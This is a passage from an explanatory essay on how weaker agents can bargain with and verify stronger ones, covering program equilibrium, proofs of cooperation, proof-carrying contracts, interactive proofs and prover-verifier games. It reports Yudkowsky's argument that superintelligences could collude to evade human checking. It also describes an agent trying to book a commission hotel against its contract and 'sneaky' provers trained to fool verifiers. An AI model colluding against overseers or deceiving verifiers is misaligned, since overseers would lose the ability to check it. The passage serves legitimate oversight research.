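Decision theorists have studied a related puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Kovařík and colleagues note that the puzzle resembles their trust game, except that the predictor follows a fixed rule instead of pursuing its own interests.

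In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. In this variant, the agent has more computing power and can replay the predictor's entire calculation to find out what is in the closed box. Once the agent knows the contents, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether the closed one is full or empty. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow that short argument. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to replay the calculation might have taken only the closed box and received $1 million.

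A formal version separates computing power from the strength of an agent's axioms. The agent considers the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove will earn the payoff being considered. Suppose the predictor has strong axioms but a limited proof budget, while the agent has weaker axioms and no limit. The agent can check the predictor's search step by step. If the search leads the predictor to fill the closed box, the agent proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If not, it proves that taking both earns $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor has a short proof of this.

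In the second case, the agent has the stronger axioms but limited computing power, while the predictor has the weaker axioms and unlimited computing power. The agent can't replay the predictor's search, but its axioms imply that anything the predictor proves is true. With enough computing power, it can prove that the closed box is full exactly when it takes only that box, so it takes one box and receives $1 million. Having stronger axioms than the predictor helped the agent here, whereas having more computing power hurt it in the first case.

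Taking both boxes may be reasonable for the agent in the first case, although it costs the agent almost $1 million. The agent's axioms cannot establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent has no proof that the prediction is reliable.

### People who face a less sophisticated opponent

In *Coordination and Sophistication* (2022), Alaoui, Janezic and Penta tested whether seeming more sophisticated can be a disadvantage for human players. They gave 183 people at Pompeu Fabra University a test of strategic or abstract reasoning. They then told the 106 high scorers and the 43 low scorers which group they were in, while the other 34 played without labels.

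In the main game, two players each chose between two options and got nothing unless their choices matched. One option paid 50 to the first player and more to the second, and the other did the reverse. The higher amount was 51 in one version and 70 in the other. Players knew their opponent's label but could not communicate and did not learn the results. The table shows how often they chose the option that paid them more.

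| Player | Higher payoff | Against a high scorer | Against a low scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorer | 51 | 54.4% | 34.9% |
| High scorer | 70 | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Low scorer | 51 | 62.8% | 53.5% |
| Low scorer | 70 | 60.5% | 60.5% |

High scorers gave way much more often when they faced a low scorer, and the difference was statistically significant in both versions. The low scorers' behaviour did not change significantly with their opponent's label.

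The labels affected who got the better outcome more than how often the players matched. With a higher payoff of 70, the percentages imply that a high scorer and a low scorer would match about 53% of the time, compared with 44% for two high scorers. With a higher payoff of 51, the rates would be 54% and 50%. Giving way did not necessarily leave the high scorers worse off. With the payoff of 70, they would average about 29 against low scorers, who would average 34, but only 26 against each other.

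Alaoui and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people keep thinking as long as the possible gain justifies the effort. A player inclined to give way could be missing a payoff of 70, while a player inclined to hold out could be missing only 50. Players are therefore more likely to stop thinking once they settle on their own favourite. A high scorer expects a low scorer to have stopped there, and so gives way.

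On this account, the low scorers did not win because they were in effect leaders. The researchers tested the leader explanation directly with a second game, in which both players got 130 if both held out and 170 if both gave way. If only one held out, that player got 230 and the other got 190 or 220, depending on the version. A leader would hold out in this game too, so high scorers should again give way more often to low scorers than to other high scorers if the leader explanation is right. In the 190 version they did the opposite, holding out 34.9% of the time against low scorers and 19.2% against high scorers. In the 220 version, the figures were 25.5% and 22.9%, not a significant difference.

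This is good evidence against the leader explanation but weaker evidence for the researchers' own. Their model predicts that high scorers will hold out more against low scorers only in the 220 version, where the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

These players had to guess what a less sophisticated opponent would do, but an agent that reads its opponent's code can find out. In the second game, a program whose code shows that it always holds out would earn 230 against any reader that maximizes its own payoff, because the reader gets 190 or 220 by giving way and only 130 by holding out. Disclosing a fixed program can therefore give a player the leader's advantage, even though being thought unsophisticated doesn't reliably do so.

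### Programs that can change course

The leader's advantage also depends on the program staying fixed. Suppose the demand game is repeated, and the stronger agent writes 5 every round. A program that can only write 9 keeps earning nothing, and so does the stronger agent until it switches to 1. A player that reconsiders every round would notice that writing 5 earns more than 9 and lower its demand. If the stronger agent foresees this, it has no reason to accept 1.

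The blackmail that Gilboa and Samet describe has the same weakness. It works because the weaker player chooses an automaton once and cannot revise it. In a repeated coordination game, the advantage disappears if the weaker player is limited only by poor memory and always does what seems best at the time, given what it believes has happened so far. Such a player may be as limited as an automaton, but its limits don't commit it to anything. The same is true of an agent that makes a new plan at every step, or one whose owner can replace its code when talks stall.

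### Refusing greedy demands

A stronger agent could also decide how to treat greedy demands before it predicts any particular one. Soares and Fallenstein call the general method policy selection. The agent looks for the best policy, a rule for how to act on each possible observation, rather than the best action given what it has observed.

One example involves a blackmailer who has an agent's source code and can predict its behaviour. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer is cautious and will release the virus only if the agent is almost sure to pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay, because paying is cheaper than letting the virus run, so the blackmailer releases it. An agent that uses policy selection instead compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. It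 chooses to refuse, because the blackmailer would never release the virus against an agent that refuses, and it loses nothing. This agent benefits from being read, because the blackmailer holds back only after seeing that it would not pay.

In a second version of the story, the blackmailer copies the code before the agent can modify itself. An agent that considers only what its choices cause sees no benefit in adding a refusal now, since the change can't affect the copy that the blackmailer is studying, so it remains open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein favour updateless decision theory, under which the agent recognises that the copy will reason exactly as it does. If the agent decides to refuse, the copy will too, and the blackmailer will see this.

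In the demand game, the stronger agent could adopt a policy of answering any demand up to 5 with the remainder and any larger demand with 10. A human who knew this policy would ask for 5, and each side would get 5. But the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example already uses a version of updateless decision theory, and it still writes 1. The human asked for 9 because of the agent's reputation as a predictor and would have done so whatever its policy. Given that demand, refusing would only cost the agent $1.

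A policy of refusal deters only those who can find out about it. Under one-way reading, the weaker agent can't learn the stronger agent's policy from its code, which protects the weaker agent from threats. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online discussion of the economist's book, quotes a similar case in which a firm makes itself unable to hear its debtors' threats by hiring a collection agency. It also quotes Schelling's comparison of two drivers. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide, while a driver who threatens to ram a parked car has to carry out the threat. The weaker agent's fixed demand is like the parked car because it leaves the stronger agent to decide whether there is a conflict.

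The stronger agent may still gain from refusing if it expects to meet many weaker agents and can build a reputation. Suppose they would all demand 9 from an agent known to give in, but a fraction *x* would demand 5 from an agent known to refuse. Giving in earns 1 per encounter and refusing earns 5*x*, so refusing is better if more than one in five weaker agents lower their demands in response.

The stronger agent also has to choose its policy early enough. If it waits until it has predicted a demand of 9, it will be tempted to accept. If it decides before it has thought much, it may choose a bad policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski (2017) asks whether there is a principled way to avoid both mistakes. The agent in question gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets the probabilities of mathematical statements the way a market sets prices. These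 probabilities are chaotic at first and become more reliable later, but by then they may reflect facts that the agent needed to ignore when choosing its policy.

### The race to commit

A stronger agent that rejects demands above 5 is holding out for an equal split, but it could just as easily reject demands above 1. If the weaker agent knew the limit was 1, it would ask for 1, and the stronger agent would get 9. Each agent therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. If both commit to getting 9, their demands total 18, more than the 10 available, and both get nothing.

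The risk is large even if both sides choose sensibly. Suppose each must choose its number without seeing the other's. In one equilibrium, each writes 9 with probability 8/9 and 1 with probability 1/9. Writing 1 is sure to earn 1, and writing 9 earns 9 × 1/9 = 1 on average. No other number does better, so neither side has a reason to change. Both write 9 about 79% of the time (64/81). Each side averages only 1, although they could have had 5 each.

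Racing also means committing with less information. A retailer that values a unit at $100 but has fixed its offer at $90 will lose the deal if the seller's minimum turns out to be $95, even though the two had $5 to share.

Under one-way reading, the stronger agent can see that the weaker agent has committed, but the weaker agent can't see whether the stronger agent has. If the stronger agent has already adopted a policy of rejecting demands above 5, the weaker agent may still ask for 9, and both will get nothing. If the weaker agent could read this policy, it would ask for 5 instead.

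## The view that the weaker agent is shut out of agreements

A weaker agent can make a fixed demand without reading the stronger agent's code, because the stronger agent does best by meeting it. The weaker agent has more trouble with agreements that the stronger agent would gain by breaking, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is safe only if its cooperation depends on what the stronger agent's program will do, and it can't find that out when only the stronger agent can read the other's code. On the most pessimistic view, the weaker agent cannot take part in such agreements.

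Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this claim in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot join coordination schemes between superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, because humans "can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, Yudkowsky would expect them to cooperate with one another but not with people.

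The next item on the list applies this to the plan of staying safe by having AI systems check each other's work. Suppose a system that secretly values only staples designs a nanotechnology device, and a system that secretly values only paperclips inspects the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design, and an inspector that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve. Yudkowsky thinks no human-level intelligence could verify it, so the human overseers could not make the same deal.

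### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky states the claim in a few lines. Here is the argument in more detail for a single exchange in which both sides move at once.

1. Without a court or future dealings, an agent that would gain by breaking an agreement keeps it only if breaking it would change what the other side does.
2. The weaker agent's move can depend on the stronger agent's program only if the weaker agent can tell from the code what that program will do.
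3. The weaker agent cannot tell.
4. Therefore, the stronger agent breaks any agreement that it would gain by breaking, and the weaker agent, expecting this, does not cooperate either.
5. Superintelligences can tell what each other's programs will do, and they all gain if they cooperate.
6. Therefore, the superintelligences cooperate with one another and leave the weaker agent out.

The inference to the fourth line is sound. If the weaker agent makes the same move whatever program it faces, the stronger agent can switch to a program that defects and lose nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that, in any equilibrium without random choice, a player that can change its move without the other side noticing must already be making its best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that reply is to defect. Whether the weaker agent can tell what the stronger agent will do depends on how programs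 check each other.

### Why two conditional cooperators cooperate

The best-studied conditional cooperator searches every proof of up to *k* characters, where *k* is its proof budget, for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

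Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Andrew Critch proved this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which adapts a 1955 theorem by Martin Löb to proofs of limited length. Each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, so each seems to be waiting for the other until both searches run out. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two copies would do, about 95% expected both to defect.

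Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement has a proof. "Both copies cooperate" meets this condition, because it is clear from the code that each copy cooperates once it finds a proof that the other will. The argument for two copies with budget *k* has four steps.

1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a short proof, both copies cooperate." Here "short" means well under *k* characters. Logicians can construct such a sentence by encoding text as numbers.
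2. Imagine that S has a short proof. Adding a check that this really is a short proof of S turns it into a proof that both copies cooperate, because that is what S then implies. The longer proof still fits within *k* characters.
3. Both copies would find the longer proof and cooperate. So if S has a short proof, both copies cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so the reasoning up to this point proves S.
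4. That proof of S is itself short. It is the same for every budget except where it has to write out the number *k*, and even a budget of a billion takes only ten digits to write. For large enough *k*, S therefore has a short proof, and it follows from S that both copies cooperate.

The same reasoning can produce defection. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", appeared in an earlier example against an opponent that always defects. When two copies of CupodBot meet, the self-fulfilling statement is "both copies defect", so with a large enough budget they find a proof of it and defect. CupodBot therefore does worse against its own copy than a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation.

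### When the proof budgets differ

The two programs need not be copies or have equal budgets. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld agrees that the budgets can differ as long as both are large enough.

Critch's theorem covers two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other cooperates. The programs have base search budgets *m* and *n*, and each adds an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. For any two programs of this kind, there is a threshold *r* such that both cooperate whenever *m* and *n* are above *r*, even if *m* and *n* differ. If checking a proof inside the system takes a proof of proportional length, which Critch considers realistic, an allowance of slightly more than 6*ℓ*² characters is enough for an opponent of *ℓ* characters.

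A gap in ability does not by itself shut the weaker agent out, because the ratio of *m* to *n* doesn't matter. An agent whose budget is just above the threshold can cooperate with one whose budget is a million times larger. But the threshold depends on the two programs, and Critch proves only that it exists. The stronger agent's program must also provably follow the rule, and the proof may be very long if the rule is buried in a huge program. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to identify the program. If a program has a billion characters and no shorter description, any proof about it needs roughly a billion characters or more.

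Suppose the stronger agent submits a conditional cooperator of that size with a search budget of a trillion characters, while the weaker agent has a fixed budget of a million. The weaker agent finds no proof that the stronger agent will cooperate, so it defects by default. The stronger agent then can't find a proof that the weaker agent will cooperate, because none exists, so it defects too. Both earn 1 instead of 3, although each would have cooperated if it had found a proof that the other would. Raising the stronger agent's budget would not help, because the weaker agent's budget would have to be at least a thousand times larger for an agreement to be possible.

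The weaker agent may fail well before its budget runs out, because the budget limits the length of a proof, not the time it takes to find one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever order a program searches in. Two copies of DupocBot that try the known proof of their cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. This helps a weaker agent with familiar opponents, but with an unfamiliar one it has to find a proof itself unless the stronger agent supplies one.

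### Running the other program instead

For an agent that checks by simulation, the obvious rule is to run the other program and copy its move, but two programs that both do this never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two copies of this program meet, each simulation usually starts another, until one copy cooperates outright. At 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. Every program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate.

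An opponent that always defects earns 5 in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

A weaker agent can use the method without understanding the other program's code, but it needs enough compute for every run. Suppose both agents use Oesterheld's rule, but the stronger agent's program also does a trillion steps of other work each time it runs. The chain of simulations includes the stronger program about ten times on average, so the weaker agent needs about ten trillion steps and must give up if it has only a million.

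The outcome then depends on what the weaker agent does when it gives up. If it defects, the stronger agent discovers this with little effort and usually defects too. Both agents still cooperate outright 5% of the time, so the weaker agent averages about 1.3 and the stronger about 1.1. If the weaker agent cooperates when it gives up, the stronger agent can switch to a program that always defects and earn 5 while the weaker agent gets nothing.

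The two agents don't have to use the same method. Oesterheld explains in the interview with Filan that a program that works by proof can cooperate with one that works by simulation. The first program only has to prove that if it cooperates, the second will too, which follows from the second program's instruction to copy it. This would suit an unequal pair, since the stronger agent has the compute to simulate and the weaker agent needs only a short proof. But it works only if the stronger agent submits a program as simple as Oesterheld's.

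### How hard short programs are to analyse

Proofs about programs can be difficult even when the programs are only a few lines long. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. They conjectured that with large, equal budgets, DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. The programs seem to differ only in having "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, but Critch and colleagues could not assume that the same swap would leave the rules for checking proofs unchanged.

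In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a proof system they designed so that swapping the symbols for the two moves turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. A proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot would therefore become a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. DupocBot searches for the first proof and CupodBot searches for the second, so with equal budgets either both searches succeed or both fail.

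If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved a false statement, which the system rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and earns 5, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. The statement each program tries to prove is true, but neither can prove it within the budget they share, however large it is.

The theorem covers only equal budgets, but it shows why a weaker agent takes a risk if it cooperates whenever it can't work out what the other side will do. Even a conditional cooperator no stronger than itself would take advantage of this.

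Duclaux and colleagues also formalised their theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formalisation took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. About 96,000 of those lines help prove that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length, a fact needed for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. They studied 12 short programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. They settled the outcome for 69 pairs and left nine open.

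In the open cases, one program has to prove that another program's search will fail. For example, one of the 12 programs searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with DupocBot, because its search finds nothing. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within its own budget that the other program cooperates, and nobody knows whether such a proof would fit. A proof that a search fails may have to be longer than any proof the search examines. This problem could be much harder for a weaker agent if the stronger agent's move depends on a trillion-character search finding nothing.

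Experts have also made mistakes about these programs. Critch and colleagues described one that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other side's defection. Their answer to an exercise marked "easy" was that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large budget it defects against everyone. The program defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, the other side defects", and in logic that statement counts as true when the program doesn't cooperate. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem it has a proof.

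These results make it more plausible that a weaker agent cannot check a stronger one by proof, since a real agent may have billions of parameters. They also give reason to doubt that two superintelligences could easily check each other.

### When the stronger agent needs the weaker one

In the failed agreement above, the stronger agent lost as much as the weaker one. Critch and colleagues observe that DupocBot does not reward a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, so the stronger agent has a reason to make its program easier to check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement would raise its payoff from 1 to 3, so it would gain as long as making the change reduced that payoff by less than 2. If the weaker agent's cooperation added only 0.02 to its payoff, even a small reduction would outweigh the gain.

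Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends heavily on how much superintelligences would need from people. He argues in another item on the list that a sufficiently capable system could gain overpowering abilities without relying on human infrastructure. If so, humanity would have nothing to bargain with, and superintelligences could leave people out of their agreements even if people understood every line of their code. The inability to read code matters more if the weaker agent controls something that the stronger one can't take. The retailer's agent is in this position if no other agent or person can authorise payments from the retailer's account.

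Whether the weaker agent is shut out also depends on the order of moves. Suppose the stronger agent has to move first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the weaker agent's program copies whatever move it sees. The stronger agent can read this rule and work out that it will earn 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The weaker agent then also earns 3, without having read the stronger agent's code. A buyer's agent that pays automatically on delivery uses the same rule. The argument for exclusion therefore applies mainly when both sides move at once, when the stronger agent moves last, or when the weaker agent cannot see what the stronger one has done.

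The weaker agent could also rely on a belief about the stronger agent instead of a proof. But if the weaker agent would hold that belief whatever program the stronger agent submitted, the stronger agent could defect without losing anything. So the belief has to rest on evidence that would have been different if the stronger agent's program defected.

### Would superintelligences all cooperate with one another?

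Yudkowsky expects the superintelligences to cooperate because they can reason about each other's code, or about probabilities over what that code might be. Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues offer some support. Each simulation started with a random mixture of eight programs that could read each other fully, and programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations in simulations with ten programs. But the researchers chose the programs, including DupocBot, and matched them only in pairs with equal proof budgets. The same eight programs also have equilibria in which everyone defects, so being able to read each other does not guarantee cooperation.

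One reason for doubt is that a more capable agent may also be harder to read. Oesterheld asks in the interview which real programs anyone can prove things about. Two superintelligences might each be too complicated for the other to analyse. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, but isn't sure that the results carry over. Critch and colleagues did extend the results to programs that act at random. If each program cooperates with 90% probability after proving that the other will cooperate at least that often, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. These programs still need a proof, but it can be about probabilities.

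Yudkowsky suggests a way around this difficulty. The designer in the earlier example could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence, built to divide the universe between designer and inspector. The inspector would then have to understand only the new system, not the designer. This would make agreement more plausible, but only if they could write a powerful system that is also easy to check. If they could, it would be worth asking whether humans could check such a system too. Yudkowsky assumes that checking it would take a superhuman inspector.

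Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Cooper and colleagues show that Oesterheld's method breaks down when each program has to simulate more than one other program. With 20 agents and a 5% chance of stopping, each program would start about 18 new simulations on average, so the process would usually never end.

Even programs that avoid this by simulating one other player at random may be unable to identify which player to punish. If the second of three players defects in a simulation, the defection may be unprovoked or may be punishment for the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating. Without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

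Even if 20 superintelligences could verify any agreement, they would still have to choose one, and each would want to commit first to a large share for itself. If negotiations failed and they split into rival groups, some might find human cooperation valuable, which would give them more reason to make themselves checkable by humans.

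## The view that the stronger agent can make itself checkable

When an agreement fails because the weaker agent can't follow the stronger agent's code, both lose. The stronger agent is better able to fix this, since it chooses which program to submit and can do most of the work of explaining it. It can reason from axioms that the weaker agent trusts, attach a proof to its code, answer the weaker agent's questions, or send a simpler program to act in its place.

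### Reasoning from weaker axioms

Even a short program may rely on axioms that the weaker agent has no reason to accept. A theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything that follows from them, is sound if it proves only true statements. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory that covers arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove its own soundness or that of a stronger theory. If the stronger agent reasons in a stronger theory than the weaker agent does, the weaker agent can't be sure that the stronger agent's conclusions are true.

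One proposal from decision theory is for the stronger agent to restrict itself to a third theory, T3, weak enough for T2 to prove sound. The weaker agent can then accept whatever the stronger agent concludes in T3 without repeating the work. But the weaker agent also has to know that the stronger agent has restricted itself. The stronger agent can show this by making the decision in the first few steps of its program, so that the weaker agent can run those steps itself.

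Suppose the retailer and the seller have agreed on a price of $90 for a unit that is worth $100 to the retailer and $85 to the seller. No court will enforce the deal. The seller's agent decides on Monday whether to ship, and the retailer's agent decides on Tuesday whether to pay, without knowing whether the unit has shipped. The seller's agent reads the retailer's code and ships if it concludes that the retailer's agent will pay.

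If that conclusion is sure to be right, the retailer gains $10 by paying and nothing by refusing. If the retailer's agent can't establish that it is, the agent may treat the shipment as already settled. Paying would then leave the retailer $90 worse off whatever the seller did, so the agent refuses, the seller's agent foresees the refusal, and nothing ships. With the restriction, the deal can go through in four steps.

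1. The seller's program opens with a few lines that commit it to a single rule: ship if T3 proves that the retailer's agent will pay, and otherwise keep the unit. Nothing later in the program can override this rule.
2. The retailer's agent runs those lines and stops there.
3. T2 proves that T3 is sound, so the retailer's agent knows that the seller will not ship unless payment will follow. It also knows that the seller's agent will find a proof if there is a payment to predict, because a record of the retailer's program running is such a proof.
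4. Paying therefore brings the unit and refusing does not. The retailer's agent pays, and the seller ships.

The seller's agent runs the retailer's whole program, but the retailer's agent runs only the opening lines of the seller's, so the simulations don't nest forever. This restriction barely limits the seller's agent, because predicting a program by running it takes almost no logic.

The same method helps with the "agent simulates predictor" problem. A predictor can commit early to weak axioms to get the agent to take one box. The agent, which has more computing power, replays the predictor's calculation only up to that commitment, concludes that the prediction will be right and takes one box. The proposal includes no general rule for when an agent should restrict itself, so a designer may have to build in the restriction for each kind of deal.

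### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Weaker axioms make the stronger agent's conclusions trustworthy, but they don't make a long program easier to analyse. The weaker agent needs a proof about the program, which the stronger agent can supply. Checking that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones is much easier than finding the proof, which may require searching through an enormous number of possibilities.

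OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) illustrates how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it, with much of that time presumably spent on the writing. A sceptic can now confirm the result by running the checker and reading the formal statement of the theorem, which is far less work than repeating the search.

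### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, turned this difference into a procedure for safely running a stranger's program.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of the computer's memory a program may read.
2. The supplier applies a fixed mechanical procedure to its program, which yields a statement that can be true only if the program obeys the policy.
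3. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The receiver derives the statement again from the program it received, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one, and checks the proof.

After that, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without monitoring it. The receiver has to trust only its own policy and the proof checker, whose core fits in a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

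In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had already tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by other methods. Generating the proofs was the hard part, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size unless compilers produced the proofs as they translated the code.

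AI systems that write proofs have made this less of an obstacle. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's actions instead of its code. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, it must submit a Lean proof that the action keeps to the contract under every outcome allowed by an agreed model of what the action can do.

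The agency earns a commission from one hotel, and its agent tries to book a room there. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then requests a rating twice and gets 5 both times. The Airlock also blocks the agent from sending the passport to an address found in a fraudulent email. A €900 booking at a hotel rated 8 goes through, and after that the agent can prove that a booking of €1,100 is within budget, but not one of €1,101. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's €300 fee without asking the family.

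The Airlock never examines the agent, so the family's protection doesn't depend on the agent's capability or goals. This would let a weaker agent make an agreement with a stronger one without reading its code. But the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the Airlock, and Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly enough. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also covers only one agent under one contract. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant with a short certificate that can keep the agent's private data secret.

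### Questioning a stronger agent

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, instead of just checking a written proof. It chooses its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, while a dishonest one has only a small chance of convincing it of a false claim. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that an efficient verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems probably include many whose answers have no short written proof.

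Suppose the stronger agent's program takes two yes-or-no facts about a deal, *x* and *y*, each coded as 1 or 0. It defects if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, and cooperates otherwise. The formula *d*(*x*, *y*) = *x*(1 − *y*) equals 1 when the program defects and 0 when it cooperates, so summing it over all four cases counts the defections. The true count is 1, but the stronger agent claims it is 0.

The weaker agent could try every case with two facts, but 40 facts would produce about 1.1 trillion cases. A standard method called the sum-check protocol avoids trying them all by putting numbers other than 0 and 1 into the formula. In this example all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

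1. The weaker agent asks for *d*(*x*, 0) + *d*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The honest answer is *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the claim, so the stronger agent sends a false formula, say the constant 0.
2. The weaker agent picks a random value for *x* between 0 and 100, say 37. The true formula gives 37 there and the false one gives 0. The stronger agent now has to defend another false claim, that *d*(37, 0) + *d*(37, 1) = 0.
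3. The weaker agent asks for *d*(37, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The honest answer is 37(1 − *y*), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 37 instead of 0. The stronger agent has to lie again, and again sends 0.
4. The weaker agent picks a random value for *y*, say 58, and works out *d*(37, 58) for itself. The result is 37 × (1 − 58) = −2,109, which is 12 modulo 101. The stronger agent's formula gives 0, so the weaker agent rejects the claim.

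The lie would have survived only if a false formula happened to agree with the true one at the random value. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than one of the 101 values, so the chance of this happening in either round is at most 2/101, or about 2%. Replacing 101 with a larger prime makes the chance negligible. With 40 facts, the weaker agent would need 40 rounds of questions and a single calculation of its own, while the stronger agent would still have to work through the trillion cases.

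The weaker agent needs the program as a formula that it can evaluate once. That is realistic for a rule of moderate size, but the weaker agent may not have enough compute to evaluate a neural network with hundreds of billions of weights even once.

Some computations also depend on things that nobody can write as a formula, such as human judgement or the contents of the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a verifier can check such computations while looking up very few of the answers itself. This is impossible in general, because a conclusion may depend on every answer being right. But if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the answers wrong, spot checks are enough. For example, if it would hold with errors in 1% of a million answers, the paper's most efficient protocol for this case needs on the order of 100 spot checks, multiplied by a factor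 that depends on how much certainty the verifier wants.

Much of the earlier work on AI oversight relied on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. When a stronger agent makes a deal with a weaker one, there may be no second strong agent to argue the other side.

### Language models as provers and verifiers

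These guarantees depend on a verifier that follows its instructions exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that the guarantees don't hold when off-the-shelf language models play the two roles. A model acting as verifier may accept a bad argument because it is persuasive, so researchers have tried to train verifiers that are harder to fool.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained pairs of models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger prover learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge within a 45-second limit, although nobody had trained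 the prover on human feedback.

The training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced solutions that were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed both problems.

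Even after several rounds of training, a prover trained only to deceive could still defeat a verifier that had 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had 1/100 of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within the time allowed. This is encouraging for moderately unequal pairs, but it is much weaker than a proof, because a cleverer attack might have succeeded.

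### Sending a short program instead

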